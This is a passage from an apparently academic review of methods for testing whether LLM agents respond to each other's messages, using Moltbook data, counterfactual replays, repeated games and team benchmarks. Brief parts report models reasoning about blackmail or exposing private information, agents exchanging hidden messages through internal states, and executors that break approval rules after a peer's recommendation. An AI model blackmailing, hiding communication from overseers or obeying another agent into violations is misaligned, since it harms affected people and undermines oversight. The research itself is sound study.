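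These results rule out large and lasting shifts in what agents write about. They are much weaker evidence against small or brief effects. For example, an agent might comment on a post about blight, write its next post on the same subject, and then return to its usual topics. If that one post has a similarity of 0.5 to the target instead of the usual 0.2, the average over 20 posts rises by only 0.015. If the similarity of individual posts has a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 20 posts has a standard deviation of about 0.047 by chance alone, so the effect would be too small to detect in a single event.

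In this example, averaging over about 90 independent events would put the effect three standard errors above zero if every comment had it. If only one comment in twenty did, it would take about 36,000. Moltbook has that many comments, but they are not independent. Agents that comment have written an average of 390 comments, while agents that post have written an average of 18 posts, so the 20 posts before and after one comment are often almost the same as those for the next. Comparing two overlapping distributions also can't reveal an average shift this small. Detecting it requires an estimate with a confidence interval that accounts for the repeated posts.

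The choice of random posts creates another problem. Agents probably tend to comment on posts that resemble what they have just been writing about. As they move on to other topics, their posts become less similar to the target, which makes Δ negative even without any influence. If the target did make an agent's later posts more similar to it, the two effects could cancel out and leave Δ at zero. Similarity to random posts doesn't decline in the same way, because the agent didn't choose them. The agent may also have read some of them without commenting. A better comparison for each target would be a post from the same day that was equally similar to the agent's recent writing.

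Votes vary too little between posts for the test of votes to be informative. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts receive no upvotes. In many windows of ten posts, the bottom three must therefore have the same score as several others, so the test compares groups whose votes barely differ.

### Signs of adaptation

Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about votes. They compared posts by 9,214 agents with the agents' profile descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents wrote posts that were less similar to their descriptions than before. They interpret this as a response to social reward.

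But agents seem to move away from their descriptions anyway. In the same paper, the average similarity between agents' descriptions and everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on their first day to 0.476 by the seventh. New members often start by introducing themselves, which would make their first posts unusually similar to their profiles. Splitting an agent's history at almost any date could therefore show a decline. The token-trading posts may have added to the decline, since they made up 57% of all posts and most appeared on a single day, February 9. A fair test would repeat the comparison with random dates and without those posts.

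Hostility seemed to spread within threads. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments on it were hostile, compared with 3.6% of comments on other posts. Agents answering hostility in kind could produce this pattern, but so could a divisive topic or a few hostile agents that gather in the same threads.

The best evidence of response in Feng and colleagues' data is a set of complaints. As the token-trading posts spread, agents in unrelated communities began to write about them. Of 886 posts about the token-trading posts, 305 were complaints, including one in which an agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some owners may have told their agents to complain, but nobody would have written these complaints without the token-trading posts, so they show that what some accounts posted changed what others wrote. An average over all posts would hide this effect, because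 the complaints are a tiny fraction of more than a million posts.

### Influence or like joining like

Communities on Moltbook can become more uniform without any agent changing. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 communities for about 100 days, until May 6. Posts became significantly more similar to each other in 12 communities and significantly less similar in eight. If agents were adapting to their communities, the long-term members should have grown more alike, so Li, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents' posts did not become significantly more similar in any of the 12 communities that had converged.

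Newcomers seemed to fit their communities from the start. An agent's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community it appeared in, compared with 0.34 to another community chosen at random. Agents whose writing was more typical of their community also stayed longer, though only by about two days on average. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities become distinctive because they attract and keep agents that already fit, rather than because agents adapt.

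The first post is weak evidence for this, because an agent may read a page of a community's posts and, within seconds, write one in the same style. Its first post would then fit well because it responded to what it read, and it would have nothing left to adapt to in later weeks. A first post may also fit because of its topic, since a first post in a cybersecurity community will usually be about cybersecurity. Li, Han and colleagues found that the agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in fit. But the agents' standing instructions, which are not public, are probably a much better predictor of what they will write.

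This is an example of a general problem. As Li, Han and colleagues note, Shalizi and Thomas proved in 2011 that observational data on social networks generally can't separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. Suppose two agents have instructions to promote the same token from March. Both are interested in finance, so they comment on each other's posts in February. In March, one starts promoting the token a day after the other. The log shows contact followed by one agent taking up the other's subject, even though each was following its own instructions.

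Transfer entropy would be positive here even if neither agent influenced the other, as with the trading agents that acted on the same news a day apart. Controlling for what each agent wrote before doesn't help, because the instruction had no visible effect until March. Here the two agents' instructions are related through homophily, because the analysis looks only at agents that chose to interact. On Moltbook, only the owners know those instructions.

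An experiment could separate the two explanations. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human website in which a single randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Moltbook's operators could similarly randomize which posts appear in each agent's feed and check whether the agents' own posts changed. Similarity between agents could not explain a difference, because the agents would not have chosen what they saw.

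### The record up to July

The latest data show no sign that Moltbook has become a place for conversation. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the number of new posts had been falling since the second week, while comments fluctuated around a stable level. Tens of thousands of agents were active for less than two weeks and only hundreds for three months or more, so most agents have little time to be influenced by anyone.

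Agents on Moltbook also sort themselves by topic less than Reddit users do. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many members and measured how similar their posts were. On Reddit, the average similarity within a group was 0.61, compared with 0.34 when the researchers shuffled the communities between groups. On Moltbook, the figures were 0.43 and 0.35. If agents seek out communities that suit them, they do so much less consistently than Reddit users did.

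The two longest studies disagree about whether communities are growing apart. Li, Han and colleagues found that the average difference in vocabulary between communities rose by a third, while Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the topics of communities moved closer together towards the end of July. The studies cover different communities and periods, and the second uses only post titles. Sample size may also affect the first study, which measures difference as the mutual information between a word and its community, because estimates of this are too high in small samples. If the number of posts per week falls, two communities can appear to grow apart even when their language has not changed.

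Di Ciocco and colleagues' data extend five months beyond the March checklist, which is long enough to see whether agents began to answer comments on their own posts. But their analysis of who comments on whom combines all six months into one network, so it can't show whether that happened.

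## Changing a message and replaying the decision

Researchers who run their own agents can save each context, change one message in it and rerun the decision. This tests responsiveness directly, because the two contexts differ only in that message, so a shared model, prompt or piece of news can't explain a difference in what the agent does. Outsiders can't do this with Moltbook's agents, because the logs don't include what the agents read.

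### The procedure

A replay starts from the receiving agent's full context just before a decision, including its instructions, the history and anything it had fetched from memory. The researcher replaces the message, runs the model and records the action. The researcher must also rerun the model with the original message, because a model that generates text partly at random can produce a different action even when nothing has been edited.

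Suppose an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma has received the message "I will cooperate". It cooperates in 80 of 100 reruns with this message, and in 77 of another 100. When the message is changed to "I am going to cooperate", it cooperates in 74 of 100 reruns, and when it is changed to "I will defect", in 30 of 100. Chance alone would often produce differences of 3 or 6 percentage points. The difference of 50 points is far larger, so the agent responds to the action promised in the message.

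If the software reports the model's probabilities, a single run can replace the hundred. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had models answer with one letter, A or B, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

This shortcut fails for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run. It also doesn't work for models such as Claude, whose word probabilities researchers can't see.

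Experiments with the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves and vote to eliminate them, show why edited replays should be compared with an unchanged rerun. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, saved 30 seven-player games at the start of each day and replayed the days. Even when they changed nothing, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. If they had compared edited replays only with the original game, they would have attributed these differences to the edit.

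### Counterfactual influence

The idea comes from research on agents that learn by trial and reward. Jaques and colleagues asked how agent B's action probabilities would have differed if agent A had acted otherwise in the same situation. Their measure of A's influence through action a is

c(a) = Σ p(b | a, z) log₂ [p(b | a, z) / p(b | z)],

where the sum runs over B's possible actions b, and z is everything else that B's choice depends on. The term p(b | z) is B's average behavior over all the actions A might have taken, weighted by how likely A was to take each. The sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For communication, a message takes the place of A's action.

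In the example, suppose the sender was equally likely to promise cooperation or defection. The receiver cooperates with probability 0.8 after the first promise and 0.3 after the second, so its average is 0.55. The influence of the first promise is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.45) = 0.20 bits,

and that of the second is 0.18 bits. Their average, 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between message and action in this context. This holds in general. The formula for mutual information averages the logarithm of p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)), and p(a, b) is p(a) × p(b | a). The p(a) cancels, which leaves the average of c(a) over A's actions.

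The formula is the same, but in a replay the probabilities come from changing one action while z stays fixed, instead of from counting which actions occurred together in a log, where a common cause can affect both. The two agents that shared a prompt but had no contact had a mutual information of 0.32 bits in their log, but their counterfactual influence on each other would be zero.

To keep z fixed, Jaques and colleagues had to hold constant both what B saw and the internal memory of its neural network. For a language model, saving the context is enough to keep z fixed. But if the agent searches its memory again after the edit, the new message may change what it retrieves, and the replay will measure that effect as well.

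One agent can influence another in this sense without communicating. Jaques and colleagues built a small world in which one agent was trapped in a box and another could either free it or eat apples. The second agent opened the box in 88% of runs when it was rewarded for influence, and never without that reward. The measured influence jumped when the box opened and the trapped agent became able to do something new.

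Weighting messages by how often the sender uses them can also hide a response. If the sender promises cooperation 99% of the time, the average influence falls to 0.008 bits, even though the other promise would still change the receiver's action probabilities by 50 percentage points. It is therefore better to report the difference in action probabilities as well, or to weight the possible messages equally.

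### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues developed a similar measure at about the same time and called it the causal influence of communication. In each test game, they showed the receiver every possible message and recorded its action probabilities for each one. They computed the mutual information between message and action separately for each game and averaged the results. Unlike instantaneous coordination, this measure can detect a receiver whose best reply to the same message changes from game to game.

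Lowe and colleagues found that their agents' messages had almost no influence. A message with no effect should score 0, but the published values start from a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages. With four possible messages, the floor was 1.386 and the average was 1.408. With ten, both were 2.303. The messages did predict the sender's own next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.20, and it was still 0.20 when they trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery.

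The cause was the agents' design. Each agent was a neural network whose early layers fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the message. During training, the early layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for. The message output used the same information, so its messages varied with the action too. Even when Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, the mutual information was 0.17. With separate networks for messages and actions, it fell to 0.03.

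The receivers had little reason to listen because the messages were redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, and these networks predicted it about as well from the game's rewards alone as from the rewards and the message together.

Language model agents could easily show the same pattern, because one model writes the message and chooses the action from nearly the same context. The message may therefore predict the action even if nobody reads it.

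### Alternation in games without messages

Lorè and colleagues ran the largest replay study of language model agents in repeated games. They used one small open model, with 7 to 9 billion weights, from each of four families: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony, the same games Buscemi and colleagues used. The prompt presented each game in one of six ways, for example as business competition or friendship. In half of the 19,200 pairs, both agents wrote one short sentence before each choice, and neither saw the other's sentence until it had written its own.

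Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of this drop came from Qwen and Granite, whose switching fell by 83.2 and 73.5 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five.

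Switching could fall so far for Qwen and Granite because, without messages, 91.5% of Qwen's agents and 83.2% of Granite's switched actions at all nine opportunities. They did this even in Harmony, where action A is always the better choice. In 591 of Qwen's 600 Harmony pairs, both agents alternated throughout. In 434 of these, both chose A in one round and both chose B in the next, which looks like close coordination in a log.

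Three explanations do not account for agents that alternate in step. An agent that chose A at random with a fixed probability p would switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. An agent that preferred one letter would repeat it. Two agents that copied each other's last move would repeat their opening move forever if they opened alike, and would alternate out of step if they opened differently.

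Lorè and colleagues conclude that the in-step pattern excludes mutual reciprocity. It does exclude copying, but two agents that each did the opposite of their partner's last move would also alternate in step, as in the example from the section on transfer entropy. The 157 Harmony pairs that alternated out of step are more informative, because agents that oppose their partner would each keep repeating their own move if they opened with different moves. Agents that reverse their own last move alternate whether they open alike or differently.

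The simplest explanation is therefore that Qwen's agents avoided repeating their own last answer and ignored their partner, though different pairs could have followed different rules. Changing the partner's last move in a saved context would show whether each agent responded to it, but Lorè and colleagues replayed only games with messages.

### Seven versions of one decision

The drop in switching alone does not show that agents responded to each other's messages. Agents in the message games also had different instructions, wrote a sentence of their own and saw extra text just before choosing, any of which could have broken the alternation.

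To separate these possibilities, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from the message games and computed P(A) for each under seven versions of the text just before the choice. The rest of the context stayed the same. Some versions used a dummy text of plain facts, such as that the sky is blue. From the probabilities p and q of choosing A in two consecutive rounds, they computed the expected rate of switching:

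E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, E is 0.74. The table shows how much each version lowered expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative value means the version raised expected switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message, shown as the partner's | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
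| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.38 | 1.27 | −0.50 | −2.10 |
| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.73 | 1.59 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Dummy text, shown as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen, the partner's real message steadied the agent considerably more than unrelated text did, though unrelated text produced more than half of the effect. In Falcon, the real message steadied the agent no more than unrelated text did. If the experiment had only compared receiving a message with receiving none, it would have shown an effect in both models, and researchers might have attributed it to communication in both.

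Lorè and colleagues emphasize another comparison, in which both texts appear to come from the partner. In every model, agents switched less after the real message than after the dummy text, by 21.12 points in Qwen and between 4.93 and 10.17 points in the others. But this comparison partly measures how agents react to a strange partner, since it is odd to remark that the sky is blue just before a strategic choice. The dummy text increased switching in all four models when it seemed to come from the partner, and in Gemma and Granite this increase accounts for the whole difference.

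The label also mattered. Labeling the partner's words as the partner's, rather than as the agent's own, roughly tripled their effect on Qwen. But when the agent's own words were labeled as the partner's, they had just as much effect as the partner's actual words. This doesn't necessarily mean that content is irrelevant, because two copies of one model with the same instructions may have written nearly the same thing.

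Expected switching is also an indirect measure of response. Suppose a message raises P(A) from 0.1 to 0.9 in every round. The agent's usual choice reverses, but expected switching is 0.18 in both cases, so the measured effect is zero. The near-zero values for Gemma and Granite are therefore not evidence that these models ignored their partners.

Another experiment confirms this for both. Lorè and colleagues set the partner's last action to A or B and gave the agent one of two standard messages, in which the partner said it would pursue either mutual benefit or its own highest score. The table shows how many points more switching they expected after the selfish message than after the cooperative one:

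| | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner last chose A | 3.20 | 39.79 | 11.90 | 19.91 |
| Partner last chose B | −3.64 | −0.80 | −24.32 | −12.70 |
| Average | −0.22 | 19.50 | −6.21 | 3.61 |

The effect of the message changes sign with the partner's last action, so averaging over histories nearly removes it in Qwen and greatly reduces it in Granite. A replay study that pools all histories can therefore miss a response, much as instantaneous coordination does when it ignores context. Gemma, which had barely reacted to whether a real message was present, reacted strongly to which of the two messages it received.

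### Wording and meaning

Each of the two standard messages had only one wording, so part of the difference in their effects may come from the wording rather than the meaning. *Compared to What?* found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed almost as many, 14.1%.

Comparing the edited run with an unchanged rerun does not solve this problem. In another experiment in the same paper, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase should also change about as much text as the edit. Harmless paraphrases flipped between 6% and 14% of a smaller model's answers to one question as the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%.

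The paper also recommends comparing probabilities instead of counting changed answers, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change that leaves the most likely answer the same. One suitable measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where P and Q are the action probabilities with the two messages, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two equally likely messages, this is the same as the average influence. It is 0.19 bits when "I will defect" replaces "I will cooperate" in the earlier example, and 0.004 bits when "I am going to cooperate" does, about what chance alone would produce with 100 reruns of each. A researcher can subtract the second value from the first for every saved decision and test whether the average difference is above zero.

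Paraphrases can change a message's meaning. Li, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite Werewolf speeches with different kinds of politeness. When it turned direct statements into hints, two human readers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases, so the researchers left hints out of the replays. A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the comparison stricter, because a genuine response to the message has to exceed a larger baseline.

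In the Werewolf replays, wording had little effect on votes. Rewriting a message in simpler or more elaborate English changed about 2 percentage points more votes than rerunning it unchanged, and about 4 points more than paraphrasing it neutrally. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. If the speaker instead accused a different player and many votes changed, wording would be unlikely to explain the change. Li, Liu and colleagues did not test this because they were interested only in style.

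### Messages the sender would not write

A replacement may have little effect because it does not fit the conversation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in models' own reasoning. They inserted sentences that might deter a model, such as expressions of doubt, into its reasoning about whether to blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences the model produced when they resampled it at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior.

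Changing another agent's message may be less of a problem, because that message need not fit the model's own reasoning as closely. But the dummy text in Lorè and colleagues' games suggests that unlikely messages still cause problems. Their experiment with standard messages had a related flaw, because even in round 1 the prompt described the outcome of a previous round that never took place.

The easiest way to change a message is to rerun the sender from its saved context until it writes something different. To test the effect of a particular fact, one can change what the sender knows and let it write the message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) used this second method on agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. The receiver answered 72.9% of questions correctly with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another question. After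 the sender's fact was changed, the receiver gave the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a change of answer alone, because it shows that the receiver followed the content of the message.

Deleting the message is a weaker test. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks may fail on unfamiliar input, so performance can drop after a deletion even if the messages carried no useful information. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses the comparison with no message to test whether the presence of a message matters, and tests separately whether its content does. Removing the message is still useful for measuring what an agent would have done with the extra turn alone. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for agents that solve problems.

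### From one decision to a whole game

The replays by Lorè and colleagues described so far are all open loop. They change one decision, hold the history fixed and stop there. In a closed-loop test, the changed decision enters the other agents' contexts and the game continues.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. Suppose two agents cooperate until either one defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. In open loop, a certain message raises one agent's chance of defecting from 0 to 10%. In closed loop, if that agent receives the message before each of ten rounds, cooperation breaks down in 65% of games.

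Granite shows a gap of this kind. Allowing messages reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games, but in the replays, its expected switching was slightly higher with the partner's latest message than without it. The replays used histories from games with messages, so the context still contained the earlier messages and the steadier play that had developed with them. Deleting only the latest message therefore can't measure the effect of messages over the whole game.

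Lorè and colleagues ran one closed-loop test, in which they altered the model's internal activity instead of a message. They computed the difference between its activity after cooperative messages and after selfish ones, and removed that component whenever the agent chose an action. When they did this at the most sensitive layer in Qwen's Prisoner's Dilemma games, switching rose from 6% to 70%. They did not remove a random component for comparison, so removing any component might have caused some of the increase.

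The Werewolf replays are closed loop within a day, meaning that the agents produce new speeches, votes and night actions from the first rewritten speech onward. Chance differences also grow during the replay, which helps explain why so many votes changed even without an edit. To limit this, Li, Liu and colleagues reused everything the agents had produced before the first rewritten speech, so the edited and unedited versions were identical up to that point. Their 4,335 replays cost about $195, so tests of this size are affordable.

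A closed-loop effect also doesn't show who responded to whom. If a rewritten speech changes a player's vote, that player may have responded to the speech itself or to a third player who answered it. An open-loop replay of the vote, with only the original speech changed, can distinguish these cases.

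## Whether agents on a shared task use each other's answers

Many teams of agents answer questions, write database queries or carry out office procedures. These tasks have correct results, so researchers can ask both whether an agent responded to a teammate and whether the response was useful.

Agents' messages don't reliably show whether they use each other's answers. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the contents of 41,330 team discussions. In teams set up to debate, between 21% and 50% of messages referred explicitly to another agent's answer or reasoning, depending on the model and the type of task. In other team designs, the share was usually below 10%. But an agent can copy an answer without mentioning it, or discuss another agent's answer and still keep its own. Testing whether a message affected the receiver's decision requires replaying that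 decision with the message removed or changed.

### Four outcomes of receiving a message

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such replays with five receivers on five benchmarks. A sender, usually GPT-4o-mini, answered each question. The receiver then got the sender's reasoning and answer, along with the evidence it needed to answer by itself, such as relevant passages or a description of the database. In the comparison run, a placeholder such as "N/A" replaced the sender's message.

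Each question then has one of four outcomes. The table gives the counts for two of the 25 combinations. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, and BIRD questions require writing a database query.

| Effect of adding the message | GPT-4o-mini on MuSiQue | Kimi K2.6 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 23 | 6 |
| Right to wrong | 9 | 24 |
| Right both times | 68 | 51 |
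| Wrong both times | 60 | 69 |
| Total | 160 | 150 |

By this count the two receivers were equally responsive, since the message changed whether each receiver's answer was right on 20% of questions. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 48% to 57%, while Kimi's accuracy on BIRD fell from 50% to 38%. This difference is probably due mainly to the quality of the messages. The sender was right on 56% of the MuSiQue questions, more often than GPT-4o-mini without help, but on only 39% of the BIRD questions, less often than Kimi without help.

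Across all 25 combinations, messages changed 297 of the 2,667 answers that receivers got right alone (11%). They also corrected many wrong answers. Gong and colleagues estimate the average effect on accuracy at −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to +3.3. Because harmful and helpful changes offset each other in this average, an effect near zero is not evidence that agents ignore each other.

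The four outcomes also miss some responses. A receiver that drops its own wrong answer for the sender's different wrong answer counts as wrong both times. Checking whether the receiver's answer matches the sender's can catch this, but the answers may also match because both agents made the same error independently. When GPT-4o-mini received a wrong BIRD query from another copy of GPT-4o-mini, it ended up with the sender's error 93% of the time, and it might have made many of those errors without the message. That is much less plausible when the receiver's answer was right without the message. Gong and colleagues checked 82 cases in which a right answer became wrong, and in 77 of them the new answer was the sender's.

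Whether a change counts as harmful depends on the benchmark's answer key. In one case from *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), a receiving agent had to find the local temperature. Without the sender's message, it chose to call the weather tool, the correct choice according to the key. The sender wrote that a previous step had already called the tool and that the result should be in the stored messages, so the receiver tried to read those instead. The record did list an earlier call, so the sender's advice was at least reasonable.

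### Reversing the conclusion

If a receiver uses a message, its answer should change when the message's conclusion does. Gong and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite each message so that a right conclusion became wrong or a wrong one became right, and left the receiver's evidence unchanged. The table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA also require combining facts from several passages.

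| Benchmark and sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right (100 questions) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA, wrong (100) | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, right (90) | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |
| MuSiQue, wrong (70) | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, right (104) | 54.0 | 82.7 | 10.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, wrong (16) | 17.1 | 18.5 | 64.5 |

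In every row of the table, scores are higher when the conclusion is right, and this held in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested. In the main experiment, correcting a wrong conclusion raised the score by 42.2 points on MuSiQue (95% interval 31.6 to 53.1), 22.7 on HotpotQA (15.1 to 30.4) and 46.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA (25.0 to 67.9). Corrupting a right conclusion lowered it by 39.4, 35.9 and 72.1 points, respectively. The HotpotQA effects differ from those in the table because they come from a separate run.

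Following the message was often sensible. On the MuSiQue questions that the sender got wrong, the receiver scored only 11.0 alone, so it risked little by adopting a corrected answer. The first row is more worrying, because adding a corrupted message to the evidence lowered the receiver's score from 90.8 to 57.0.

The rewriting changed more than the conclusion, since only about 60% to 73% of the wording stayed the same. The corrected messages may also contain better arguments, because a stronger model wrote them with the evidence in front of it. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which Qwen3.7-Max changed only the answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. The rest of the message still supported the right answer. They used questions that the receiver had answered correctly from the evidence alone, and counted how many it now got wrong:

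| Receiver | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

The sender's stated answer had a significant effect of its own on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek on both MuSiQue and HotpotQA, even when the argument above it supported a different answer. Kimi hardly reacted to a changed answer, but after reading the sender's original messages, it lost 24 of the 75 BIRD answers it had got right alone. Across the 21 combinations with the necessary data, 90% of such losses occurred when the sender was wrong. A sender's real mistake usually comes with reasoning that supports it, and tends to occur on harder questions, where the receiver may be less sure of its own answer.

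### A message written for another question

A receiver may also change its answer merely because its context contains more text. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of Qwen models, across seven combinations of model pair and benchmark. A helper agent wrote background knowledge for a multiple-choice question without answering it, and a receiver read this before choosing an option. In the control, the receiver read background knowledge written for a different question.

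The mismatched message changed between 4% and 30% of the receiver's answers. The models always picked the most likely next word, so rerunning them on the same input changed no answers. Even a change that isn't random therefore doesn't prove that the receiver used anything relevant in the message. The right message changed more answers than the mismatched one in all seven combinations and led to more correct answers in six of them.

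Random-looking changes in answers can also make messages seem more valuable than they are. Researchers sometimes run a question with and without a message and count the question as solvable if either answer is right. Suppose an agent alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an irrelevant message turns 5 wrong answers right and 8 right answers wrong. Accuracy falls to 57%, but an oracle that always picked the better of the two answers would score 65%. Li and colleagues used mismatched messages and reordered answer options to build a null model that changed as many answers as the real messages did. This model reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain. Text messages did better than the null model in all seven combinations, and the difference was significant in five. But when the null model also had to change the same numbers of right and wrong answers, the difference was significant in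 only two of the six combinations where this was possible.

A mismatched message can make an agent less accurate than no message would. In one experiment in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the receiver answered 72.6% of science questions correctly without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message for another question. The 34-point gap between the two messages shows that the receiver depended on their content. The benefit of communicating was only 8.2 points, measured against no message because that is the usual alternative to a good one.

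It also helps to record which answer the receiver switches to. If a mismatched message ends with "the answer is B" and the receiver changes to B, the receiver has used the message's content without detecting that the message was about something else.

### Delivery conditions

The same message can reach the receiver in different ways, and comparing several of them separates the possible reasons for a response. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, Zhu (2026) used teams of two specialists, a coordinator and an executor. The coordinator recommended an action, and the executor then chose between checking the prerequisites before carrying out a task, carrying it out directly, and doing nothing. Carrying it out directly broke the rules if, for example, an approval was missing. Zhu saved 959 recommendations and delivered each in five ways:

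| Delivery | Rule violations |
|---|---|
| Original message | 22.7% |
| Same message, different sender label | 22.2% |
| Neutral text with the same number of words | 6.3% |
| Message masked | 4.2% |
| Message delivered after the decision | 1.7% |

Masking the message removes its content, its presence and any instruction it contains together. Neutral text of the same length keeps a message in place, so the 16.5-point difference between it and the original comes mostly from what the original recommended. Delivering the message after the decision checks the design, because the message can no longer affect the choice. The executor had no recommendation to read in either of the last two conditions, so the difference between them probably comes from how the prompts presented the missing message.

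Changing the sender label altered 60 of the 959 actions, or 6.3%. This may be no more than variation between runs, since 7.3% of prompts produced at least one different action when Zhu reran 192 of the originals twice without changes. Gong and colleagues also found little effect from labels. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 64 HotpotQA questions that it could answer correctly alone and on which the sender was wrong. The model no longer gave the right answer on 17 questions when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 16 when it attributed it to an unverified tool, and 18 when it gave no source. With no message, this happened on one question.

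The overall violation rate combines two opposite effects. When the coordinator had recommended acting directly, the executor broke the rules in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when it read the neutral text. When the coordinator had recommended checking first, the executor broke them in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with the neutral text. The executor almost always followed the advice, so whether communication helped depended almost entirely on what the coordinator recommended. The groups differ in other ways, since some models recommended direct action much more often than others. But Zhu also replaced some recommendations with safe or risky ones, and the executor's violations fell or rose accordingly.

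Zhu designed a second set of tasks so that the executor needed information only its teammates had. The executor completed the task safely in 88.7% of runs with the real message and 14.6% without it. When the message contained the wrong information, the executor did so in 1 of 240 runs. The large benefit of the real message is unsurprising given this design.

### Blocking attention to a peer

With open models, researchers can leave the message in the context and stop the model from reading it. A language model mostly carries information from earlier text to later text through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mix of earlier positions. Setting the weights on the message to zero stops later positions from taking in information directly from it. Goodall and colleagues blocked messages this way in a model that only read transcripts. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral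 and colleagues (2026) blocked them in the agents that made the decisions.

Their agents were three copies of one small model that answered a question separately, read each other's responses and answered again. If an agent first answered X and a peer answered Y, the adoption margin is

m = ln p(Y) − ln p(X),

where p is the probability the agent gives each answer after reading its peers. A positive margin means the agent now prefers the peer's answer. They then measured the share of the peer's influence that blocking removes:

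Share removed = (m with message − m with message blocked) / (m with message − m with neutral filler).

Suppose the margin is 1.0 with the message and −1.0 when filler of the same length replaces it. If blocking lowers the margin to −0.6, it removes 1.6 of the 2.0-point difference, or 80%.

Blocking attention from all later text to the peer's message, in every layer, removed 80% of the message's influence in Qwen3.5-9B, 132% in Llama-3.1-8B and 117% in Gemma-4-E4B. These percentages aren't literally shares, since a value above 100% means that blocking pushed the agent further from the peer's answer than filler did. Blocking probably also disturbs the model in other ways. To check for this, Batra and colleagues blocked an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response, which raised the peer's influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. However, they blocked this text only at the point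 of decision, which is a milder intervention.

The remaining 20% of the influence in Qwen probably also comes from the message, through the 24 of its 32 layers that don't use ordinary attention. These layers carry earlier text forward in a running summary that the block can't reach. This makes the method less reliable for models of this kind, and it can't be used at all on models whose internals are closed to researchers.

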